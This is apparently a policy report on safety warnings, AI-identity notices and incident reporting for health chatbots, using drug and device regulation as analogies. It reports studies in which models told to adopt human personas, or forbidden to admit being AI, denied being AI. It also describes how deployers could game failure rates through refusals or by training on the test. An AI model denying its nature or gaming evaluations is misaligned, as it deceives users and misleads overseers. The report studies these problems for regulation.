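| Age group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychotropic drugs | Suicides |
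|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | +21.7% | No change |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | +33.7% | No change |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | No significant change | No change |

The researchers used poisonings with psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquillisers, as a stand-in for suicide attempts, because hospitals recorded self-harm inconsistently. In an earlier validation study, about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts, but they made up only 38% of all attempts.

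Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, point out that two of the researchers who had validated this measure objected to Lu and colleagues' use of it. They add that five other studies found no rise in attempts or suicides, and that it seems illogical for fewer prescriptions to cause more overdoses of psychiatric drugs. Mark Olfson suggested in PsychiatryOnline (2014) that drug misuse might explain the increase, since accidental poisonings with stimulants had also risen. A BMJ blog quotes a letter from Catherine Barber, Deborah Azrael and Matthew Miller, who concluded that attempts and deaths had not increased. Lu's team conceded that the measure was imperfect, but reported that in three of its health systems, 62% to 80% of adolescents' poisonings with psychiatric drugs were suicide attempts.

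Antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 0.7 percentage points, which was almost a third of those who would otherwise have been taking the drugs. This weakens the objection from critics Spielmans and colleagues that use changed by less than one percentage point. Poisonings rose by about 2 per 100,000 adolescents, while 696 fewer per 100,000 received an antidepressant. If the fall caused the rise, there was one extra poisoning for every 350 or so adolescents who went without the drugs, which is not absurd.

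Lu and colleagues' own cross-check is more damaging. When they counted poisonings with any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 13.9%, and the increase among young adults, which had been the largest, disappeared. The original effect was also small, at about 77 additional poisonings among 2.5 million young people.

Stephen Soumerai, who worked on that study, later led a review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024). Of the 34 studies his team found, 11 met its standards for research design. The team concluded that mental healthcare fell after the warnings and that poisonings and suicide deaths then rose. Soumerai advised the FDA to move the boxed warning into the label's routine warnings or perhaps drop it (Patient Care Online, 2024). Only one of the 11 studies measured whether doctors monitored patients more closely. It found no increase,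 but the reviewers urged caution because there was so little research on the question, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

Trends in prescriptions and suicides are poor evidence for either side, because the two have moved in opposite directions in some periods and together in others. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* reports that in Britain and the Netherlands, changes in antidepressant use after the warnings were temporary, and use of the main class of antidepressants doubled over ten years. Spielmans and colleagues cite later American data in which prescriptions and youth suicides rose together. In *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, Whitely, Raven and Jureidini (2020) accuse opponents of the warning of citing population studies misleadingly.

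The disagreement continues. On 15 October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced that antidepressant leaflets would gain a boxed warning pointing to information about suicidal thoughts. It expects manufacturers to add a patient card to each pack and plans a leaflet on benefits and risks for 2027. Six days later, Pies and a co-author reviewed 13 studies and reported that antidepressants seemed to protect adults overall and did not increase suicides among the young. Both positions could be right, because a drug can cause suicidal thoughts in a few patients without causing more deaths.

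It is much less controversial that the warning reduced prescribing, or at least stopped it from growing, and that the effect spread to adults, whom the warning did not mention. A 2012 review by Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues found a similar pattern in 49 studies of FDA warnings on 16 drugs or drug classes. Warnings recommending closer monitoring generally led to less use of the drug, but only small and brief increases in monitoring. Many other warnings had a delayed effect or none. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US government summary of the review, notes that use also fell modestly among patients who were not at risk.

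Doctors can stop prescribing a drug more easily than they can arrange weekly appointments. Newspapers simplified the message further. Lu and colleagues quote the headline "FDA links drugs to being suicidal". According to Pies, the current US health secretary has wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning also covers homicidal behaviour.

A warning about a chatbot could go wrong in the same way. A company might want users to keep asking its chatbot about their asthma but to call an ambulance when an inhaler stops working. Some users who read the warning may stop asking altogether. That does no harm if they call a doctor instead, but some can't afford a visit. A warning should therefore recommend something that readers are able to do.

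### Disclaimers in chatbot answers

AI companies have mostly relied on a much vaguer warning, which their models now give less often. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each, and looked for disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

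The 2022 figure comes from one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, while later figures include other companies' models. But disclaimers also became rarer among OpenAI's own models, since GPT-4 gave one 16.5% of the time and GPT-4.5 never did. The researchers sent their questions through an API, so they would not have seen any notice that a product such as ChatGPT displays beside the conversation. They also did not count advice to see a doctor, which is arguably more useful than a disclaimer. Their 2025 figure for questions about medical images, 1.05%, is doubtful because they report rates between 26% and 69% for one of that year's four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those rates would put the average at about 10%.

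The disclaimers were never concentrated where mistakes are most dangerous. Over the whole period, they appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medication safety.

The disappearance of these warnings matters more if they changed what people did. In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answer began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker, statistically insignificant effect. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested three ways of discouraging overreliance, including a disclaimer, with 400 people. All three made people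 less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at judging when to follow the AI.

A warning's effect probably depends on how much readers can learn from it about the answer they are reading. An expression of doubt helps if the model is wrong more often when it expresses doubt. A disclaimer on every answer can only make people trust all of them a little less, including advice to call an ambulance. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer is a good idea, but putting one on every answer would probably teach people to skip it.

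### Notices that the chatbot is an AI

Whether a model says it is an AI depends heavily on its instructions, so a company that has to tell users they are talking to an AI may fail to do so if it leaves this to the model. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked six models questions such as "Are you a human?", running 7,000 tests on each. With ordinary instructions, five of the six nearly always identified themselves as AI. When the instructions gave the model a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When the instructions forbade the model to admit being an AI, every model's rate was below 1.5%. Adding an instruction to always disclose the truth did not raise the rate above 25%.

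The study tested older models, such as GPT-4o, with a single question in English, so the exact rates may not hold today. But the finding about personas matters for small deployers. If the six-person firm names its sleep coach Jane to make the app friendlier, it may unknowingly lead the model to deny being an AI. The firm should ask its own product whether it is an AI, in several wordings, before it promises users an honest answer.

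An on-screen label does not depend on the model, but Gausen and colleagues point out that companies tend to print it small, people stop noticing it, and telephone calls have no screen. They propose that models disclose their identity whenever someone asks, which also lets users enjoy a role-play without interruption. This does not help people who never think to ask, so a voice product also needs a spoken notice at the start.

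The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have argued that repeated reminders, which several states require every three hours, could harm people who are isolated or distressed. Most of these users already know that they are talking to software, and some confide in it because no person will judge them. Being told again that nobody is there could make a lonely person feel worse, or end a conversation that was keeping them calm. The researchers base this argument on research on loneliness and attachment to chatbots, not on a trial of the reminders. The argument is plausible enough that a legislature should want a trial before it requires frequent reminders for everyone. In the meantime, a reminder that falls due during a crisis could at least come with an offer of a person to talk to.

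### The case against consumer disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect most of these notices to fail. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that disclosure is one of the most common and least successful ways of protecting consumers. Every step often fails, from choosing the right facts to getting people to use them. Many people don't want to study data to make an unfamiliar decision, and those who try find the documents too long and too numerous. When lawmakers add a notice, they seldom consider all the others that people already ignore.

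Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not think plainer language solves the problem, because a mortgage or a cancer treatment is complicated however simply someone describes it. They also blame disclosure for crowding out better remedies, since it requires almost nothing from a legislature and lets it appear to have acted. They think people mostly want advice, such as a recommendation or a rating.

Defenders of disclosure reply that it works better when it is short, appears when people are choosing and lets them compare options, as restaurant hygiene grades do. In 2003 the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles by about 20%. But in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data and found no convincing evidence of an effect, because a salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced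 had distorted the comparison. The trials of the drug facts box now give the defenders better support, but only for the claim that a good format improves understanding and choice.

The critique of mandated disclosure fully applies to a paragraph of terms that users accept when they install an app. It applies less when a user mentions an asthma attack and the app responds with a sentence telling them what to do. That sentence is closer to the advice Ben-Shahar and Schneider recommend than to the data they distrust. Their point about the accumulation of disclosures still holds, so a rule should allow only a few such warnings and reserve them for failures that could kill or seriously injure someone.

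### Rewriting a disclaimer

A typical disclaimer on a health chatbot might read:

> AI can make mistakes. This is not medical advice. Consult a professional.

Suppose that a deployer has registered and run a test with 100 separate asthma emergencies, and its chatbot wrongly advised waiting in 12 of them. It could replace the disclaimer with this:

> If your inhaler isn't helping, or you are too breathless to finish a sentence, call 911 now. In tests, this chatbot wrongly told people to wait in 12 of 100 asthma emergencies.

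The action comes first because a breathless person may not finish reading. It depends on signs people can check themselves, so they do not have to judge whether the chatbot is right. The number is a plain count, not a relative change. The range around it, roughly 6% to 20%, belongs in the test report.

The deployer should first try to fix the fault, then warn users about whatever remains. It also has to decide when the warning appears. If the chatbot has trouble recognising an asthma emergency, the warning cannot depend on the chatbot recognising one. A simple filter for words such as "asthma", "inhaler" and "can't breathe" would show the warning to many people who don't need it, but would rely much less on the judgement that failed in the test.

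The deployer should test the wording too, using the trials of the facts box as a starting point. It would show the warning to people with asthma, including some who read poorly, and ask what they would do and what "12 of 100" refers to. If many think 12 of every 100 users are in danger, the deployer should rewrite the sentence.

The next step is a randomised trial with four groups. One would see no warning, one the generic disclaimer, one the new warning, and one the new warning without its second sentence. The fourth group is needed because the number could backfire if people who read that the chatbot was wrong 12 times in 100 conclude that it is probably right this time. Each participant would talk to the chatbot about one emergency and one mild case, then choose what to do.

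In Bean and colleagues' trial, about 43% of people with a chatbot chose the right action. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 53% at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.10² ≈ 390 people.

Four groups would need about 1,560 people. Paying each of them £2.25, as Bean and colleagues did, would cost about £3,500, which most companies could afford. A small deployer could use wording that another company or a charity had already tested, as long as it put in its own failure rate.

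The mild cases would show how many unnecessary ambulance calls the warning causes. Suppose that 1,000 users mention breathing trouble and 20 of them are having an emergency. If the warning raises the share who call an ambulance by 10 percentage points among those 20, two more of them will call. If it also raises the share by five points among the other 980, it adds 49 unnecessary calls. An emergency service might or might not accept that trade-off, so the deployer should ask before the trial and register the limit on unnecessary calls.

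A trial that shows the warning once can't measure whether people still read it the tenth time. After release, the deployer should compare what users do when they first see the warning with what they do on later viewings. Adults stopped taking antidepressants after a warning about children, so the deployer should also check whether people with other urgent symptoms, such as chest pain, have stopped asking for help.

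## Reporting failures after release

Some harms are too rare for any test before release to reveal. Drug regulators have the same problem, so they keep collecting evidence for as long as a drug is on sale.

In a 2017 study in *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that 32% of them later had a safety event, which the researchers defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals.

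According to MDedge, most trials used to approve a drug enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, a trial of 1,000 people has only about an 18% chance of including at least one such case.

Later safety actions seem to be common when the FDA approves a drug on early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found at least one for 69% of 52 such cancer drugs, after a median of 2.2 years. That figure includes ordinary new label warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so it isn't comparable with their 32%.

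A rare failure could be discovered much faster in a popular chatbot. A failure that affects one user in 5,000 would affect 60,000 of the 300 million people who bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. But someone has to count these cases, and most of the affected users have no reason to report them.

### How reports reach the FDA

Patients and doctors can voluntarily report a suspected drug reaction to the FDA. CU Anschutz's *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, a university guide to the drug database, explains that manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive from consumers and health professionals. The FDA also has a class of expedited reports, due within 15 days.

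For medical devices, more organisations have a duty to report. The table follows FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, and the last column gives a rough counterpart for advice-giving AI.

| Who must report | What | To whom | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | FDA | OpenAI, for ChatGPT |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | The sleep-coaching firm, which sells a product built on OpenAI's model |
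| Importer | Malfunctions | The manufacturer | The same firm |
| Hospital or nursing home | Suspected deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | A clinic that licenses the app |

Manufacturers and importers normally have 30 days to report a failure. A manufacturer has five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

The importer's duty would suit the six-person firm well. If the firm's app gives a suicidal user no crisis number, the cause may be training that only OpenAI can change, so a report sent only to a regulator might never reach anyone who can fix the problem.

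In March 2026 the FDA began moving its reports into one public system, which publishes them as they arrive instead of once a quarter. The agency had been handling about 6 million reports a year in seven databases.

### What the reports miss

Most harms never reach these databases. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies in which researchers looked intensively for drug reactions and checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had not. Serious reactions also went mostly unreported, with a median of 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

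A regulator can't reliably correct the counts with a single multiplier, because the unreported share varied across studies. A share of 94% implies multiplying by about 17, but the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which implies multipliers from about 6 to 50.

Harms from medical devices also often go unreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of healthcare workers and found that about 45% had encountered a harm involving a device and 17% had ever reported one. These workers had professional training and knew they were using a medical device, neither of which is true of a chatbot user who got bad advice.

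The reports that do arrive are hard to interpret. The FDA warns that they contain the reporter's medically unconfirmed observations and opinions, and that the drug may not have caused the reaction. CU Anschutz adds that a patient and a manufacturer sometimes both report the same event. The database also can't show how common a reaction is, partly because it doesn't record how many people took the drug without a reaction.

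Many medical device reports come late. In a study of about 4.4 million reports, summarised by MedTech Dive, 71% arrived on time, 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could substantially reduce late reporting by pursuing a few companies.

Other reports have been invisible to the public. For years the FDA let some device makers send spreadsheets of incidents instead of individual reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* found that companies had reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017, and that over a million reports were in a database that only the agency could open. The FDA announced the end of the programme in 2019. But *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study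 which found that the agency had continued to allow summary reports under exemptions it never made public. In 11% of these reports, the company had wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events.

AI companies will probably also ask to group similar complaints into summaries, since a large deployer could receive thousands of them. This is reasonable if each summary states the number of events and is public.

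Incident reports are still worth having because a cluster of similar ones can reveal a danger nobody thought to test for. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls the device database a useful supplement to active surveillance, in which researchers search routine medical records for harm rather than wait for complaints.

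### Reports about AI devices

AI makes some of these problems worse. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports that the FDA received between 2010 and 2023 about devices in a dataset of 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues caution that these products may not be the worst, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

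None of the 943 reports included the location of the event. Location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works well on one population may do badly on another. In 73% of the reports, there was no indication of whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

The categories were unreliable too. The two reports classed as deaths both concerned users of the glucose monitor, but neither description connected the device to the death. Some of the monitor's 275 reports were about users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two reports, which would have ranked it near the bottom by count, but both were about emergency alerts that had failed to reach the right people.

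The legal definition of a malfunction also fits AI poorly. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, that may not be an error, since the program allowed for a 20% chance of it. If the program gives the same 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but nobody who sees one patient at a time will notice. Similarly, a chatbot's answer telling someone with asthma to wait until tomorrow looks like bad luck on its own, but like a fault if the chatbot gives 12 such answers in 100 emergencies.

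In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well reports predict recalls. They searched the FDA's device reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices, and found nothing in either source for 826. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 of those 826. A buyer who relied on the two sources would therefore have had no warning of about half the recalls. Manufacturers recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, a much higher rate, so a report is informative when there is one.

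The search may have missed some reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that device naming systems have no codes for AI, so researchers must screen reports by hand. Lin and colleagues found reports for 5.2% of the AI devices in their sample, a lower share than for other devices that reached the market by the same route. This may be because AI devices are safer or because their errors are harder to recognise.

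### What a deployer should report

Readers can learn little from incident reports alone, so a deployer should publish them with figures that help readers interpret them. An incident here means a real event in which someone was harmed or nearly harmed. The table shows an invented quarterly report for the sleep-coaching app, which now has 100,000 users.

| Entry | July to September 2027 |
|---|---|
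| Incidents by type | Ten: six about medicines, three about missed crises, one about breathing problems during sleep |
| Source and outcome | Seven from users, two from relatives, one from staff. Two people needed hospital treatment. |
| Relevant conversations | 40,000 mentioned a medicine. The app detected suicidal thoughts in 120. |
| Referrals | The app gave the 988 number in 111 of the 120. |
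| Safeguard changes | 14 August: extended the medicine filter to over-the-counter remedies, after four reports of unsafe advice about antihistamines |
| Time to fix | Median of nine days from the first report. One problem remains open after 31 days. |

The regulator should write the list of incident types, or each company will sort its failures differently. A report should not require proof that the chatbot caused the harm. Such a requirement would give companies a reason to dispute every case before filing it, and the person best placed to judge the cause may be a doctor who sees the report later.

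The line on referrals shows that nine people were not given a number to call, which the annual counts that some states require do not show. The three reports of missed crises might come from those nine people, which would point to a fault in the app's replies, or from people whose messages the app never recognised as crises, which would point to a fault in detection. The firm should investigate which explanation is correct.

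The reason for a safeguard change matters as much as its date. "Extended the medicine filter" could describe routine maintenance, but with the added explanation about antihistamines, other deployers know to check their own filters.

Deployers should measure time to fix from the first report of a problem until the product passes a repeat of the relevant test. If they measured from when an engineer confirms the problem, a company could improve its figure by being slow to investigate. Some companies would do well on this measure. OpenAI, for example, finished withdrawing its sycophantic update about five days after releasing it.

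A quarterly report is too slow for a death or serious injury. The five-day rule for urgent device reports is a better model. The regulator should publish at least the date, the type of incident and the product version. SB 53, California's frontier-model law, does not require this much disclosure. It lets members of the public report a critical safety incident to the state but exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

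### Counts, rates and who reports

Suppose that a general chatbot with 2 million users receives 40 reports of harmful health advice in the same quarter that the sleep-coaching app, with 100,000 users, receives its ten. The app's rate is 100 reports per million users, five times the chatbot's 20 per million, but the chatbot would look more dangerous in a headline that gave only the counts. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in rates, since the 95% range is about 14 to 27 per million for the chatbot and 48 to 184 for the app.

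The comparison changes again if few of the general chatbot's users ask about health.

| Measure | General chatbot | Sleep-coaching app |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Users | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per million users | 20 | 100 |
| Users who asked for health advice | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per million of those users | 2,000 | 100 |

By the last measure, the general chatbot's rate is 20 times the app's. Most of the chatbot's users were writing emails and could not have received harmful health advice, so they don't belong in the denominator. A deployer should therefore divide its incidents by the number of relevant users or conversations, and publish both numbers so readers can check the rate.

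Even the right denominator doesn't correct for under-reporting. Suppose the app has a "report this answer" button under each reply, and users report half of all failures. The general chatbot has a form several menus deep, and users report 5%. The app would then have had 20 failures and the chatbot 800. Per million users of any kind, that is 200 for the app and 400 for the chatbot, so the app is safer on this measure too, although its reported rate was five times as high.

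A rule that ranked companies by reported incidents would reward them for making the report button hard to find. Regulators should use the reports to find problems and registered tests to compare products. They should also ask companies where users can report an answer and how many steps it takes.

### The privacy cost of counting

A company has to scan everyone's messages to count conversations about suicide. The resulting labels are highly sensitive. An employee could misuse them, a thief could publish them, and a court could order the company to hand them over. Some people may stop confiding in a chatbot once they learn that software sorts their messages by type of crisis.

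Counting the cases that a safeguard missed is even more intrusive. In the earlier example of a million conversations, the classifier misses 100 at-risk conversations, which are scattered among the about 989,000 it did not flag. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those at random would have about a 90% chance of finding none. To find ten, reviewers would have to read around 100,000 private conversations, nearly all from people in no danger.

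A deployer can reduce the intrusion in three ways, each with a drawback. It can update a count as each conversation happens and store only the total, but nobody can later check whether the software counted correctly. It can ask users to volunteer their conversations for review, but people in crisis may be the least likely to agree. It can remove names before clinicians read a small random sample, but someone who describes their job, town and illness may still be identifiable. Publishing small numbers can also expose people. If an app with few users reports one suicide attempt by a teenager in Vermont, classmates may work out who it was, so the public version should combine small groups.

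The rule should therefore require less of deployers that don't already scan messages. OpenAI runs classifiers on ChatGPT messages for safety reasons, so publishing totals from them would add little intrusion. The six-person firm might have no such classifier if it left crisis detection to the model, and requiring counts would force it to start monitoring its users. It could write "not measured" in that line and rely on staged tests for its failure rate. Any deployer that scans messages to produce these figures should have to tell its users, delete the labels on a fixed schedule, and not use them for advertising.

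### A failure that journalists found

Some failures will never produce an incident report, because the person who gets the bad advice is happy with it. New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was telling people they could break the law. For example, it said that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, both of which are illegal in New York.

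The city had warned users that the chatbot might sometimes give incorrect answers, but not that it got basic housing and employment law wrong. A restaurant owner who is told he can keep some of his staff's tips has no reason to complain, and the waiter who loses the money never sees the conversation. The journalists found the errors using only the public website and some knowledge of the law.

### What outside testers need

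Testers first need somewhere to send what they find. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI, including four run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that many AI researchers didn't know the companies' reporting systems existed. The table shows what those four reporting systems accept.

| Channel | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Provides for public disclosure |
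|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | No |

A vulnerability is a security weakness, such as a way for an attacker to extract private data. A chatbot that misstates the law on tips doesn't obviously qualify, and neither does a crisis banner that disappears when a patient mentions normal blood tests. Of the four channels, only OpenAI's content form clearly covers such failures, and it offers testers the least. Companies pay rewards, called bug bounties, for some reports, but often exclude reports of harmful content.

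Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Their system, FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required fields that can send a report to several developers, public databases and coordinating bodies at once. It also collects details that most forms leave out, such as the model's version and whether the tester used the website, an API or another company's product. That last detail would help show whether a fault was OpenAI's or the six-person firm's. There is no evidence yet on whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

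Public databases of AI incidents are another option, but *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* points out that they aren't designed for incidents in healthcare.

Testers also need protection from the company whose chatbot they are testing. To find out how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, a researcher may have to send it hundreds of false messages about suicide, which could break the terms of use and lead the company to close the account or threaten to sue. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for companies to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and to give researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.

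A company's safe harbour promise should cover testers who use their own accounts, leave other users' data alone, and give the company a fixed time to repair a dangerous flaw before they publish. It should not let the company veto publication. It should also protect testers from having their accounts closed, since they can't finish a study without one. A legislature could make the safe harbour compulsory, so that a company couldn't withdraw it after an embarrassing result.

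One legitimate worry for companies is that a flood of invented self-harm cases from this kind of testing could delay their response to a real person. OpenAI's trained reviewers, for example, try to look at serious cases within an hour. A deployer could give researchers registered accounts that run the ordinary product but don't send flagged conversations to human reviewers. The deployer would have to confirm that these accounts got no other special treatment, and researchers could check by repeating a few tests from an unregistered account.

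Outside evaluators also need more access to models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the access they get when they test new models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Most can only send messages and read the replies, and they have limited technical information and only days to work. Two groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access, and the highest would let evaluators examine a model's internal workings and retrain it.

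People who test AI advice rarely need the highest level of access. They can discover that a banner doesn't appear just by sending messages, if they use the real product and not an API. But they need more information than companies usually give, including the standing instructions and the filters that were running. They also need the old version to stay available after an update. Charnock and colleagues note that other researchers can't repeat a test properly once the model has changed. Without the old version, a company could also answer any criticism by saying that it has since released a new one.

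Anyone can download the FDA's drug reports for free, without applying. Deployers' incident reports should be as easy to get, in a format that software can read. Researchers who need the conversations themselves could use a secure enclave, a protected computer system where they can run their analysis without seeing or copying the data. Charnock and colleagues caution that these systems need to become more efficient for very large computations, but analyzing a few thousand conversations about sleeping pills would not require computation on that scale.

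## Making deployers comply

A deployer that has to publish a failure rate can repair the safeguard, make the rate look better without repairing it, or publish nothing and wait to see whether anyone complains. Researchers have studied the first response in restaurants, the second in heart surgery and the third in hiring.

### Restaurants that improved on paper

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in January 1998. An inspector scores each restaurant out of 100, and a score of 90 or more earns an A to display at the entrance. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie estimated that the grades cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by a fifth. They also reported that inspection scores rose and that a restaurant's revenue began to depend on its grade. Diners switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall in admissions,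 so they concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

This result later came into doubt because the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced. Hospital admissions there would have fallen afterwards whatever restaurants did. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader ran the analysis on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

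Their criticism concerns illness, so the rise in inspection scores may still be real. But a higher score does not always mean a cleaner kitchen, because inspectors know that a point or two can decide whether a restaurant gets an A. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho had already found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, which made the grade useless to diners.

A regulator could make the same mistake with chatbots. Suppose that deployers' published failure rates fall from 10% to 4% in the first two years of a rule, while outside testers using their own conversations find 10% at the start and 9% at the end. The rule has improved the reports much more than the chatbots. The regulator will discover this only if it pays for outside tests from the first day. It would learn more by also starting the rule a year early for a randomly chosen half of deployers. If OpenAI then released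 a safer model, both halves would benefit, so the regulator would not mistake the improvement for an effect of disclosure.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, first by hospital and then by surgeon, and Pennsylvania soon did the same. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had fallen by 41% in three years.

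That figure covers only people who had the operation. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues also looked at elderly heart patients who might have needed it, and compared the two states with the rest of the country before and after the report cards. Surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but treatment cost more and sicker patients fared worse. Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had done more harm than good.

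Even with an adjustment for illness, surgeons could still have an incentive to turn people away, because they can see risks that a statistical formula leaves out. In a 1996 survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

Chatbots can turn people away much more easily than surgeons can. Suppose users ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about medicines. It gets 30% of the hardest 100 wrong and 2% of the other 900, which makes 48 errors and a failure rate of 4.8%. If its deployer sets it to refuse the hardest 100, it makes 18 errors in 900 answers, and the published rate falls to 2%. Its answers to those 900 questions are no better than before, and the people with the most dangerous combinations of pills have to ask elsewhere.

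A refusal can still be the right answer, especially if it sends someone to a pharmacist who is open. The rule should require deployers to report the refusal rate beside the failure rate, with both calculated from all the questions users asked. It should treat the exclusion of whole groups of users the same way, because a deployer could improve its figures by dropping Spanish or barring teenagers. Under Adam's Law, barring teenagers also frees the deployer from publishing most of its child safety policy.

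Training a model on the published test is another form of selection, since the deployer improves only the cases it contains. If a chatbot fails 2% of the cases in the published test and 9% of new conversations of similar difficulty, the gap is worth publishing too.

### Employers that published nothing

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. Employers that use such a tool must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tool. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city sets no minimum.

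In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. We can't tell how many of the 373 employers with no audit report found were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said it did not. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's, so two employers can use the same software and have different duties.

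One employer replied that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described similar caution among other employers. Whether applicants benefit depends on the recruiters who replace the software, and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for those recruiters' decisions.

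Several auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) said some employers had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 doesn't break the city's law, but it could help a plaintiff or a federal agency bring a discrimination case.

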